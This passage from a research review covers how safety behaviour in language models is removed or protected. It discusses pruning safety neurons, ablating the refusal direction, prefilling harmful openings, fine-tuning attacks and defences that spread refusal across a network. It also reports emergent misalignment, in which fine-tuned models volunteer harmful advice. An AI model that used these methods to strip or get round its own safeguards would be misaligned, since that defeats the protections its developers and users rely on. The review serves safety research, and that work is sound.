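The scoring may also have failed, because signed scores tend to cancel out on answers that the model itself sampled. The harmful answers came from an altered copy of each model and should largely escape this problem, but the trivia answers came from the models themselves. If the trivia scores were mostly noise, pruning by them would cause general damage, and both abilities would decline together, as they did. (The researchers did manage to disable explanations of harm by scoring a model's own answers, so the cancellation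 can't always be complete.)

### Transfer between kinds of harm

A model might have one set of weights for writing malware and another for hate speech. To test this, Orgad and colleagues chose weights using a single category of AdvBench instructions and measured harmfulness on a different category from HEx-PHI. They removed any request that belonged to both. For example, if they had chosen the weights using malware requests and were testing on privacy violations, they left out requests for malware that steals personal data.

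Pruning the weights found with one category of harmful request substantially reduced harmful answers in another for nearly every pair of categories, even with refusals removed and a harmful opening supplied. Weights found with malware requests, for example, also mattered for hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. This is close to the cross-dataset test needed to address the dispute over safety regions, although it measures harmful answers rather than refusals.

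The weights chosen for different harm categories overlapped consistently with each other and hardly at all with weights chosen for trivia. The low overlap with trivia is less informative than it looks, because the procedure subtracts weights important to ordinary tasks, which removes much of what harmful answers and trivia might have shared. Harmful answers also tend to be long guides in numbered steps, while trivia answers are short. Testing guides to harmless projects, such as building a shelf, would show how much of the overlap between harm categories comes from format.

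### Recognising and explaining harm

Content moderation needs a model that can recognize harmful content and explain why it is harmful. Orgad and colleagues tested whether a model keeps these abilities after losing the capacity to give harmful answers. The table compares this with removing refusal. In both cases, they scored the model's weights on harmful answers, then pruned those with the most negative scores to reduce harmful answers or those with the most positive scores to reduce refusals.

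| | Llama-3.1-8B, intact | Harmful answers pruned | Refusal pruned | Qwen2.5-14B, intact | Harmful answers pruned | Refusal pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests recognised | 99% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 90% | 63% |
| Harmless requests called harmful | 2% | 32% | 39% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Accuracy on six multiple-choice tasks | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

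Pruning away harmful answers leaves recognition and explanation mostly intact and damages them less than pruning away refusal does, but the difference is uneven. It made Llama call nearly a third of harmless requests harmful, and it worsened Qwen's explanations almost as much as removing refusal did. On the multiple-choice tasks, removing refusal reduced performance less than removing harmful answers did, so refusal is the more separable of the two by that measure.

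The surviving abilities are also hard to use. The researchers got the results in the table by supplying the first words of the answer. Without this, the pruned Llama model refused every request to explain why something was harmful, and Qwen refused 99% of them. Qwen also refused 91% of the time when asked only whether a request was harmful. A moderator could supply the first words too, but would need to know that it was necessary.

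Knowledge of how to cause harm also survives pruning. The researchers fine-tuned the pruned models on 30 harmful requests with answers, and this restored much of their ability to give harmful answers. The restored answers were often less useful than they looked, and some had the numbered steps of a guide but no workable content. A judge model rated how useful the answers would be to someone with harmful aims, and it gave the pruned models lower scores than intact models with the same fine-tuning, which had a median of 9 out of 10. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can still undo much of the pruning, so it offers limited protection to models whose weights are public.

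Orgad and colleagues claim that the pruned weights are necessary for harmful answers in these models, not that they are sufficient. Keeping only those weights and setting the rest to zero destroys the model, because a harmful answer also requires grammar, facts and everything else writing needs.

### "Mechanistic compression"

Orgad and colleagues propose that so few weights matter so much because alignment training makes harmful answers depend on a smaller and more separable set of weights, an effect they call "mechanistic compression". They tested this by pruning models before and after alignment at many sparsity levels and recording the largest fall in harmfulness for a given loss of trivia accuracy.

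When the models were given a harmful opening, pruning reduced harmfulness by 48% in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and by 92% in the chat version, with a loss of at most five points. The gap was much smaller in Qwen2.5-14B, where the reductions were 94% in the base version and 96% in the chat version. The Qwen base models often refused before chat training, and the researchers suspect that the models' pretraining data included examples of refusal.

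The OLMo 3 models can be studied more closely because their developers publish versions from each stage of training. The table gives the largest reductions in harmfulness for the seven-billion-weight model, with columns for how much trivia accuracy the pruning was allowed to lose.

| Training stage | Harmful opening, 5 points | Opening and refusals removed, 5 points | Opening and refusals removed, 10 points |
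|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 37% | – | – |
| Further pretraining | 46% | – | – |
| Training on long texts | 70% | – | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 39% | 39% |
| Preference optimization | 98% | 83% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 73% | 96% |

After supervised fine-tuning, pruning mostly made the model refuse more, raising its refusal rate from 46% to 96%. More than half of the apparent benefit disappeared when the model's refusals were removed. Pruning also reduced harmful answers from a model that could no longer refuse, but only after preference optimization. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had instruction tuning but no explicit safety training, resembled the supervised fine-tuned model, with a reduction of 12% for five points and 40% for ten.

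The jump between 39% and 83% is too large to dismiss, but it comes from one training run. Preference optimization teaches a model many things besides safety, and it always follows supervised fine-tuning, so either the method or the additional training could be responsible. Orgad and colleagues say a controlled experiment is needed. The loss in the ten-point column is also larger than it sounds. The final OLMo model answered only 45% of the trivia questions correctly to begin with, so losing ten points removes more than a fifth of its accuracy.

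"Compression" may also be the wrong description. Preference optimization lowers the probability of harmful answers, and a model that can barely produce them might stop after slight damage. The small number of critical weights would then be evidence that harmful answers had become fragile, but not that training had concentrated the underlying ability in fewer weights. Pruning that targets harmful answers would give much the same results in either case.

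The pattern also depends on model size. In the Qwen2.5 family, pruning could not separate harmful answers from utility in the model with 1.5 billion weights. It could in the 7-billion model, but with a considerable loss of utility, and the separation was best in the 14-billion and 32-billion models.

### Pruning against emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as dangerous medical advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues tested whether pruning could prevent it, using separate datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless extreme sports advice.

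For each subject, they fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples and had it answer 1,000 further questions. They used these bad answers to choose which weights to remove from the original model, then fine-tuned the pruned model on the same 5,000 examples and asked it eight open-ended questions. An answer counted as emergent misalignment if a judge found it misaligned, coherent and unrelated to the subject of the fine-tuning.

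Pruned models gave fewer such answers, and removing matched random weights had no effect. One model, fine-tuned on bad advice about extreme sports, suggested selling counterfeit goods when asked how to make money quickly. Its pruned counterpart suggested buying cheap items and reselling them. The pruned models still learned to give the bad advice in the training data about as well as the intact ones, so pruning limited only the spread of the behaviour. Removing weights chosen with one subject usually also helped when the model was trained on another. Pruning sometimes lowered utility, most clearly in Qwen2.5-14B, which lost programming ability in the extreme-sports test.

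Removing the weights for harmful answers to harmful requests reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less. Helping someone who asks for malware and volunteering bad advice seem to depend on largely different weights. The mechanism shared by different harmful requests therefore doesn't account for every kind of harmful behaviour.

### Unsafe tickets

*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* pursues the same goal without gradients, so it needs less memory. The title refers to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains sparse subnetworks that can do its work. The researchers propose that aligned models still contain subnetworks for unsafe behaviour and that pruning can remove them.

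They ask a model a range of questions, sort its answers into safe and unsafe with a classifier, and calculate Wanda scores for each group on the answer tokens alone. The importance of a weight is the ratio

I = S_unsafe / (S_safe + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. They prune 10% of the matrix with the highest total, recalculate, and continue until they have removed about 3% of the model. A more thorough version, called beam search, compares several pruning sequences as it goes.

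The weight's own size is a factor in both Wanda scores, so it cancels out of their ratio, apart from the effect of ε. Every weight in a column therefore gets nearly the same score, and the method should tend to select whole inputs. In all three Mistral models examined, it pruned only the matrices that take the outputs of attention heads and MLP neurons as input. These "tickets" may therefore be closer to groups of neurons and parts of heads than to scattered weights.

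The table shows the results of beam search. Unsafe answers are those the classifier flagged on HarmBench or, for LLaVA, on a set of image and text prompts. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests the model refused. A judge model rated utility from 1 to 10.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8% → 1.2% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-7B, quantized to 8 bits | 20.7% → 3.8% | 21.0% → 41.0% | 8.13 → 7.13 |
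| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 24.2% → 4.3% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small (23B) | 15.8% → 3.8% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |
| LLaVA (images and text) | 17.1% → 2.0% | 17.0% → 26.3% | 7.88 → 6.45 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 8.0% → 0.7% | 40.2% → 43.0% | 7.40 → 6.97 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.7% → 1.0% | 42.5% → 65.0% | 7.35 → 6.48 |
| Llama-3-8B, safety weakened by fine-tuning | 20.2% → 3.7% | 43.0% → 24.3% | 8.61 → 7.13 |

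Unsafe answers fell in every model, but utility also fell, and over-refusal rose in all but one. The abstract calls the utility loss "minimal", which understates a drop of up to 1.5 points on this scale. In Mistral-7B, success rates for four automated jailbreaks fell from 46–54% to 1–22%. A long prompt telling the model to put safety first did better against all but one of these attacks and kept slightly more utility, but it raised over-refusal to 60% and slowed the model down.

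The safety classifier also helped choose the training examples, so the method may partly have learned to avoid what that classifier flags. In its developer's tests, the classifier caught only 69% of unsafe content, so the true rates of unsafe answers may be higher than the table shows.

These models probably did not lose the ability to write harmful answers. After pruning, Mistral-7B assigned a much lower probability to the first word of a harmful answer and a higher probability to the words of a refusal, and its refusal rate rose accordingly. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* does not test what happens when the refusals are removed. When Orgad and colleagues ran that test on a later release of Mistral-7B, with their own method, most of the benefit disappeared. Pruning unsafe tickets may therefore work mainly by strengthening refusal.

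### How this fits with fragile refusal and entanglement

Harmful generation can be separable even though refusal is easy to remove. According to Orgad and colleagues, refusal blocks an ability to generate harmful content that safety training leaves in place. A jailbreak gets around refusal, while pruning can remove either refusal or a necessary part of the ability itself. The sets of weights the researchers chose for harmful answers, refusal and explanation barely overlap, with Jaccard indices below 0.033.

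A gate in this sense should sit in one part of the network. To test this, they pruned the chosen weights only within a run of consecutive blocks, and looked for the shortest run that had nearly the same effect as pruning all of them. For refusal, five to seven blocks were enough, or 11% to 16% of each model. For harmful answers, the shortest such run in Llama was half of the blocks, and in both Qwen models even half was not enough. Harmful generation therefore depends on a small share of the weights, but those weights are spread across the layers.

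For refusal, however, the researchers used the method of Wei and colleagues, which removes about 2,600 times as many weights as the one they used for harmful answers. Unless those weights are very unevenly spread across blocks, five blocks still contain several hundred times as many of them as the entire set for harmful answers. A search with refusal sets of similar size would be a fairer test.

*Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) places the mechanism later in the network. It uses causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a given component. In its account, early layers detect whether a prompt is harmful, and MLPs in late layers produce the response along with a signal of its harmfulness. A sparse set of neurons in the final layer then determines from that signal whether the model answers or refuses. This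 is hard to reconcile with the pruning results for Llama-3.1-8B, where removing only the chosen weights in the second half of the model left harmfulness at 0.67, the same as without pruning. Both could be right if the late layers produce the response but depend on something that the pruned early weights supply.

These findings conflict with the evidence for entanglement partly because the studies measured different things. Ponkshe and colleagues studied directions in weight space rather than sparse sets of weights. Li and colleagues found that safety regions from different datasets overlapped less once they excluded the utility weights. Orgad and colleagues also excluded the utility weights, yet pruning for one kind of harm still reduced others. However, they compared categories within one dataset, whose instructions all have a similar style, so the weights they found may vary more between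 datasets than between kinds of harm. The effect did carry over to another dataset, HEx-PHI, though it was weaker there under the hardest attack.

How separable harmful generation looks also depends on which harmless abilities one tests. It separates fairly well from trivia and mathematics, but poorly from subjects such as personal finance, which are close to what the model has learned to refuse.

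## Whether safety can be protected or spread across the network

Besides removing a model's ability to give harmful answers, developers can make it safer by making its refusals harder to remove. If refusal depends on a small set of weights, a developer could freeze those weights so that later training cannot change them, or retrain the model until refusal depends on more of the network. Freezing is meant to protect against fine-tuning, and it has worked in some studies and failed in others. Spreading refusal is mainly meant to protect against pruning, and several methods published in 2026 do this quite well. It is much less clear whether they also help against fine-tuning.

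### Freezing the safety weights

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training examples are harmless. Wei and colleagues tested whether freezing the weights with the highest safety scores prevents this. They froze those weights in Llama-2-7B-chat and fine-tuned the rest on 10, 50 or 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The table shows the attack success rate on plain harmful requests after fine-tuning.

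| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 9.6% | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 19.2% | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 28.8% | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 48.1% | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 67.3% | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Freezing 9.6% of the weights made no difference, although the safety-critical region supposedly makes up only 3%. Freezing 67% cut the attack success rate from 0.53 to 0.23 after training on 10 examples, but only from 0.94 to 0.89 after training on 100. The latter difference is five answers out of 100 test prompts, which could easily be chance.

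Even the improvement with 10 examples may have little to do with safety weights, because freezing any two thirds of a model's weights can reduce how much it learns from 10 examples. Wei and colleagues don't report a run that froze randomly chosen weights, or how well the partly frozen models learned from the Alpaca examples.

Freezing weights can fail to protect refusal because a weight's effect depends on its input. Suppose refusal depends on the product v × w, where both weights are 1 and only w is frozen. If fine-tuning lowers v to 0, the model stops refusing even though w has not changed. Wei and colleagues suggest another possibility, that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism.

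### Why other studies found that freezing helps

*Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* reports that freezing 7.5% of a model's components during fine-tuning preserved its safety. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* likewise reports that a model stays safer if its middle "safety layers" are frozen during fine-tuning.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues also try to protect safety neurons from later training, without freezing them. Their method trains refusal only into safety neurons that ordinary tasks don't rely on. Fine-tuning on an ordinary task should then mostly change other neurons. This protection depends on the later training data, since training on harmful answers would likely change the safety neurons.

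The studies may conflict partly because they froze different things. Wei and colleagues rank weights within each row of a matrix. If they also chose which weights to freeze this way, about a third of the weights in every row could still change even in the most heavily frozen model, so every neuron's output could change too. Freezing a whole layer or neuron at least keeps its response to a given input the same.

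The strength of the fine-tuning also matters. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples raised the attack success rate to 0.94, an unusually destructive result. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, the same model gave harmful answers to only about 16% of requests after training on the full Alpaca dataset. Freezing might well preserve refusal under this milder training but fail under harsher training, as it did when Wei and colleagues went from 10 examples to 50.

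Some of the gap between 94% and 16% probably comes from how the answers were scored. Wei and colleagues used phrase matching, so their 94% may include gibberish from a model overtrained on a few examples. The 16% includes only answers that GPT-4 gave the worst possible grade.

To settle the question, researchers would need to compare the freezing methods using the same training examples and the same judge, with random freezing as a control. They should also compare models that have learned the new task equally well, because a method that prevents all learning will preserve refusal perfectly.

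Freezing safety weights would still have two practical problems. Li and colleagues found that searches with different datasets select different safety weights, so a developer may freeze the wrong ones. Freezing also works only if whoever runs the fine-tuning cooperates. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can enforce it, but anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can train all of them.

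### Training a model to refuse without its safety neurons

SafeNeuron, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2026, freezes neurons for a different purpose, which is to spread refusal across more of the network. It finds the neurons whose activity differs most between harmful and harmless requests, freezes them, and gives the model further safety training. This training cannot strengthen the frozen neurons, so it should build additional ways of refusing elsewhere. Despite the similar name, SafeNeuron is separate from the safety-neuron training of Zhao, Zhang and colleagues.

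The training itself is direct preference optimization. Its loss for one request is

L = −log σ( β [ log(p(c) / p₀(c)) − log(p(r) / p₀(r)) ] )

Here c is the preferred answer, such as a refusal, and r is the rejected one. The model in training gives them probabilities p(c) and p(r), and a fixed copy of the original model gives them p₀(c) and p₀(r). The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls as the trained model favours c over r more than the original did.

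A weakness of this approach is that the frozen neurons still contribute to the model's output during training. Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal score exceeds 1, and a single neuron contributes 3. The model already refuses, so training changes the other neurons little. If that neuron is switched off during training, the score drops to 0 and training has to raise it through the other neurons, perhaps with 20 of them contributing 0.15 each. When the original neuron is switched back on, the score is 6. Removing that neuron now leaves 3, so an attacker would also have to remove 14 of the 20 others to stop the refusal.

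Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mask2Shield*, train models in this way. They first identify neurons whose activity helps to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts. They then train on about 600 pairs, each with one harmful and one harmless request, using the loss

L = 5 · L_refuse + 0.5 · L_match

L_refuse is −log p(refusal | harmful request), calculated with the selected neurons switched off. L_match keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to those of the original. At each position in an answer, it adds up

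p₀(v) · log( p₀(v) / p(v) )

over every possible next token v. This sum, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. All neurons are on for the harmless requests, and every weight remains trainable.

The table shows how many of 313 harmful requests succeeded after the safety neurons were pruned. The figures for preference optimization alone and for SafeNeuron come from the SafeNeuron paper, and Ying and colleagues measured the others with the same attack and judge.

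| Model | Original | Preference optimization alone | SafeNeuron | Mask2Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 279 | 245 | 183 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 270 | 255 | 56 | 44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 236 | 22 | 20 | 7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 261 | 142 | 54 | 1 |
| Gemma-7B | 210 | 23 | 23 | 30 |
| Phi-4 | 273 | 128 | 69 | 1 |

Across all ten models, the original versions gave 80 to 279 harmful answers, and the Mask2Shield versions gave 1 to 44. The SafeNeuron versions were much less consistent, giving 20 to 270. In Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-7B, ordinary preference optimization worked almost as well as SafeNeuron, so freezing the safety neurons added little.

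The controls are the best evidence that it matters which neurons are switched off. When Ying and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the same data without switching off any neurons, 220 requests still succeeded after pruning. When they switched off an equal number of random neurons, 209 did. When they switched off the selected neurons, only 2 did. Two other models showed the same pattern.

### Removing the neurons gradually

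In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) start from a similar idea but remove the safety neurons in stages. They rank the neurons by how differently each responds to closely matched harmful and harmless prompts, remove the top fifth, and begin training the model with preference optimization. They remove another fifth after every 200 training steps, so by the end the model has to refuse without any of the neurons on the original list. They then restore all the removed neurons.

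The gradual schedule keeps the model from losing most of its refusals and some of its general ability at the start. The original Gemma-2-2B had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.71 under a pruning attack. Removing all the neurons at the start of training lowered the score to 0.38, and removing them in stages lowered it to 0.23. Preference optimization with no neurons removed lowered it to 0.52, so ordinary safety training accounts for about 40% of the total improvement.

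The table shows results for all four models before and after the defence. The first four rows give StrongREJECT scores, and the last two give the share of requests the model answered or refused.

| Test | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning, 5 rounds | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.13 |
| Pruning, 15 rounds (defended model only) | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
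| Another pruning method | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.89 → 0.44 |
| Refusal direction removed | 0.80 → 0.08 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 0.70 → 0.09 |
| Harmful requests answered, ten jailbreak styles | 42% → 13% | 48% → 18% | 53% → 33% | 69% → 27% |
| Harmless requests refused | 2% → 4% | 5% → 1% | 4% → 4% | 3% → 1% |

The abstract reports reductions of "up to 90% for some attacks". Reductions range from 47% to 96% for the pruning attacks and removal of the refusal direction. The defence is considerably less effective in Llama-3.2-3B than in Llama-3-8B.

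The most surprising result is that removing the refusal direction had about half its usual effect on one of the four defended models and far less on the other three. Many neurons can contribute to one direction, so spreading refusal over more of them could have left the direction just as important. The training therefore seems to have changed how the models represent refusal as well as which neurons contribute to it.

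### Searching again in the defended model

A defence might protect only the neurons it trained on, leaving a new small set that an attacker could find by searching again. Testing for this requires an adaptive attack, one that takes the defence into account.

Ying and colleagues, like Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, repeated the search for safety neurons on the defended models, so both sets of figures already account for this basic adaptation. Ying and colleagues also tried a different pruning procedure on four separately trained models. It succeeded on about 96% of AdvBench requests in the original models and on at most 6% in the defended ones.

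In that test, the defended version of Gemma-2-9B had an oddly high StrongREJECT score before any pruning, 0.26 compared with 0.006 for the original, although another judge rated at most 2% of its answers to HarmBench requests as harmful. The score stayed at 0.26 through the pruning rounds. Perhaps the model had begun giving much the same reply to most prompts, and the StrongREJECT judge scored that reply incorrectly.

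An attacker can also remove more neurons. When Ying and colleagues did this to the defended Llama-3.2-1B, the number of harmful answers never rose above 18 out of 313, but the text deteriorated. A judge model rated 68% of the answers valid with 5% of the neurons removed, and none valid with 10% removed. The harm classifier still counted 16 of those invalid answers as successful attacks, so the few successes at high pruning levels may not be real.

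In Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's tests, removing more neurons helped the attacker somewhat. Between 5 and 15 rounds of pruning, the attack's score more than doubled in Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-4B, and in Qwen it was still rising after 15 rounds. The score uses the worst answer to each prompt across all rounds, so extra rounds can't lower it. Even then, it was well below the score after 5 rounds against the original models.

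*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) searches again every 200 training steps for the neurons that best identify harmful prompts. Its safety loss has three equally weighted parts: one for refusing with all neurons active, one for refusing with the identified neurons switched off, and one for keeping the output probabilities similar in both cases. As refusal spreads to new neurons, the method finds those and switches them off too.

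They tested it with two attacks whose designer knows how the defence works. The first uses the defence's own search method to find and remove safety neurons, five times in succession. The second looks for neurons that this method would miss. On Llama-3.1-8B, the first attack succeeded on 83% of requests without the defence and 9% with it, while the second succeeded on 75% without it and 5% with it. Against SafeNeuron, the first succeeded on 42% and the second on 33%.

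Gao and colleagues attribute SafeNeuron's weaker results to its fixed list of neurons. When they used a fixed list in their own method, the success rate of their main pruning attack rose from 4% to 29%. But Mask2Shield and Addition by Subtraction also use fixed lists and still do well, so searching for the neurons repeatedly is apparently not essential. Another of Gao and colleagues' controls is harder to explain, because by their account practising refusal without the safety neurons should have helped by itself. When they removed the part of the loss that keeps the two outputs similar, pruning succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 71% after refusal training with no neurons switched off.

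They also offer a proof that their method lowers an upper bound on the attack success rate. The proof assumes that the attacker cannot exploit neurons the defence has switched off, but all neurons are on in the finished model, so the proof does not apply to the model people would use. Lowering an upper bound also does not guarantee that the actual rate falls.

All of these tests remove neurons or directions. None scores individual weights to choose which to remove, as Wei and colleagues, and later Orgad and colleagues, did to eliminate refusal. A defended model might have no small set of critical neurons but still have a small set of critical weights scattered across many neurons.

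### Resistance to pruning and resistance to jailbreaks

Wei and colleagues suggested that sparse safety mechanisms make models easy to jailbreak. If so, spreading refusal across the network should also help against jailbreak prompts. It apparently did in Addition by Subtraction, where the average success rate of the ten jailbreak styles fell by 20 to 42 percentage points even though none of the training used jailbreaks. But the models also had extra safety training, and Dashtbani and Dmitrienko do not report how well that training would have worked against jailbreaks if no neurons had been removed.

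Gao and colleagues report this comparison. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, and the first row is an average over five automated jailbreak methods.

| | No defence | Refusal training only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts | 25% | 9% | 1% |
| Pruning of safety neurons | 89% | 71% | 4% |

Ordinary refusal training accounts for about two thirds of the improvement against jailbreak prompts, but only a fifth of the improvement against pruning. So spreading refusal across the network adds more protection against pruning than against jailbreaks.

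A model can also resist jailbreaks without resisting pruning. An earlier defence called circuit breakers trains a model to redirect its internal activations when they start to lead to a harmful answer. In Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's tests on Llama-3-8B, it reduced the success rate of the jailbreak styles from 48% to 16%, slightly better than Addition by Subtraction. But one of the pruning attacks scored 0.79 against it, close to the 0.84 for the undefended model. The model's refusals therefore still depended on a few neurons even though it had become much harder to jailbreak, which counts against using sparsity as a general measure of how brittle a model's safety is.

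### Costs in utility and over-refusal

Training a model to refuse under difficult conditions could easily teach it to refuse too much. Mask2Shield reduces this risk with a loss term that trains the model to match the original model's answers to harmless requests. Without this term, 27 to 73 of 100 answers to school mathematics problems contained refusal phrases, depending on the model, and with it none did. However, mathematics problems look nothing like harmful requests, and Ying and colleagues did not test harmless requests that sound dangerous.

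The effect on general ability varied by model. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 74% to 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, but fell from 64% to 62% in Llama-3.2-3B and from 33% to 26% in Gemma-7B.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python program, and found almost no change in over-refusal. The test probably makes the method look better than it is. They used 100 of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest for the test and included the other 150 in the training data, so the models had been trained on very similar questions. With only 100 test prompts, changes of two to four points could also be due to chance.

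On four of the five benchmarks, no model lost more than 3.7 points, and on the fifth, TruthfulQA, scores rose by 9 to 14 points. All five are multiple-choice tests, so they may understate the damage, but the side effects seem mild next to those of DeepRefusal, an earlier defence that trains a model while removing its refusal direction. In the same comparison, DeepRefusal also resisted most of the attacks on Llama-3-8B, but the model refused 48% of the harmless requests.

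NeuronGuard's side effects are the hardest to judge. Gao and colleagues applied it while fine-tuning models for particular tasks, and measured accuracy only on those tasks. Most drops in accuracy were small, but Qwen2.5-7B fell from 65% to 58% on GSM8K. They did not measure over-refusal, and every part of their safety loss uses harmful requests, so it does not reward the model for answering harmless ones. The task in the main experiment was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, so a model that did this well and refused everything else would have scored almost perfectly on both accuracy and safety.

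### Harmful fine-tuning remains untested

Ying and colleagues exclude retraining attacks, and Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude adversarial fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues show that a model can still refuse harmful requests after training on a harmless task if the developer adds safety training at the same time. They don't fine-tune the finished model on harmful answers, which anyone with its weights could do. The comparisons with SafeNeuron also omit this test.

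Spreading refusal across the network may not help much against fine-tuning. An attacker who prunes a model has to find the neurons that matter, and removing too many neurons ruins the model's text. Fine-tuning doesn't require this search, because the training algorithm adjusts whichever weights reduce the loss. In the earlier example, an attacker who prunes has to find 14 of the 20 new neurons, whereas fine-tuning can weaken all 20 at once. Spreading refusal might still slow fine-tuning if the training has to change more of the network before refusal disappears.

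A fairly simple experiment would be to fine-tune an original model and its defended version on the same harmful examples and compare how many examples each needs before it stops refusing. Including a third version that had the same safety training with no neurons switched off would help researchers tell whether any extra resistance came from the additional refusal examples alone.

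## What easy removal shows about the depth of safety training

Pruning, fine-tuning and jailbreak prompts can all stop a model from refusing, and researchers often explain this by calling safety training "shallow". They use the word to mean at least four things. Safety training may change little beyond the first few words of an answer. It may depend on few weights. A short round of fine-tuning may undo it. Or it may leave the model's knowledge of how to cause harm in place. Safety training can be shallow in one of these ways and not in the others.

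### The first few words of an answer

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured how far into an answer safety training reaches. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers written in advance and compared the next-token predictions of a chat model and its base version at each point in the answer. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the KL divergence between their predictions was much higher at the first few tokens than later.

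Stock refusals help explain why safety training is easy to remove. Llama-2-7B-chat began its reply to 96.1% of the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". After an opening like that, even a model without safety training usually continues harmlessly. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers supplied "I apologize, but I cannot" as the first words. For the Gemma base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its effect by making a few opening phrases more likely.

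The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

p(harmful answer) = p(opening) × p(rest | opening)

Suppose a model begins a harmful answer with probability 0.001 and, once it has begun, completes it with probability 0.9. It almost never gives the answer on its own, but if someone else writes the opening, it completes the answer with probability 0.9. Ordinary safety training does little to lower the second probability, because example refusals don't begin with half a harmful answer, and RLHF scores the model's own answers, nearly all of which soon start with a refusal.

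When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate against Llama-2-7B-chat was 42.1%, and it rose to 57.0% with 40 tokens. These rates are better evidence than the KL divergence, because two models may agree on later words only because a half-written answer leaves few sensible ways to continue. They also show that safety training affects more than the opening. Even with 40 harmful tokens supplied, 43% of the answers did not get the judge's highest harm grade, the only one that counted as a success.

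The weakness persists in current models. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that supplying an opening raised the model's compliance with harmful requests from 0.3% to as much as 99.4%.

Models seem to detect harm later in an answer, even when they keep writing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the markers that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and examines the model's activations at those markers. These activations separate harmful from harmless answers, more clearly the further the answer has gone. Activations at the ordinary words of the answer give a much weaker signal.

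Safety training can also affect later parts of a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of preference optimization that suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard form at tokens 20 to 100, averaged over three models. The models also became more resistant to attacks that supply the opening of the response.

### How the four meanings come apart

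Qi and colleagues tried to deepen Llama-2-7B-chat's refusals with what they call safety recovery examples. They trained the model to refuse 256 harmful requests, and half the time the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on ordinary instructions paired with the original model's replies. The table shows attack success rates before and after this training.

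| Attack | Original | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Appended string (AdvBench) | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Manipulated sampling (HEx-PHI) | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Fine-tuning on dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |

The model now refused well past the opening, at little cost in the quality of its ordinary answers. But fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples still removed most of its refusals. Safety training can therefore be many tokens deep and still be easy to undo. (Some of the improvement may come from the extra refusal examples themselves, wherever in the answer the refusal began.)

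Safety training can work throughout an answer and still depend on few neurons. Circuit breakers can act at any point in an answer, yet Dashtbani and Dmitrienko could still break the safety alignment of a model trained with them by pruning its safety neurons.

When Wei and colleagues froze the weights with the highest safety scores, fine-tuning on harmless instructions still undid refusal. Brief fine-tuning therefore does not work only by changing a few critical weights.

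In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed most text about dangerous biology from their models' training data. The models had no refusal training for an attacker to undo, but they also knew little about the subject. The defences that spread refusal across more neurons, by contrast, make refusals harder to remove but leave the model's knowledge intact.

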